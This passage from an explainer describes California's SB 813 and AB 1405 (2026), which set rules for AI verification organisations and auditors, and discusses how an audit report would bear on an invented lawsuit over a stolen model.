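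The governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. The agency must consider each applicant's expertise, independence, and ability to assess an AI system's risks, and must regularly revise its criteria as technology and best practices change. But each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so the law does not create an official list of controls for weights. BSA, a software industry group, objected that the bill sets few objective minimum qualifications for verifiers.

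Developers do not have to hire a verifier, and doing so can affect their liability only slightly. In a lawsuit alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A judge would probably have admitted such an audit as evidence anyway. A hospital attacked with a stolen model might also argue that the clause does not apply because its case concerns careless storage, which is not obviously development, modification or use. The clause also does not require the developer to have passed the audit, so a critical report could help the hospital.

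The governor signed a companion bill, AB 1405, at the same time. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), it regulates auditors, not developers. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency before selling or conducting an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. They may not review their own work or take a job with a company while auditing it. They must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist and keep their evidence for at least ten years. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration. The law gives audited companies no protection from lawsuits.

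An auditor's report under AB 1405 must list each deficiency the auditor found and, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably fix it. If the developer in the invented theft had commissioned such an audit, the report might have recommended a hardware key for the contractor months before the theft. Following that advice would probably have prevented the theft, but if the developer had ignored it, the report would have been the best evidence for the hospital's lawyers. Neither law requires the audit or offers developers much in return for it, so a cautious developer with weak security may well decide not to order one.
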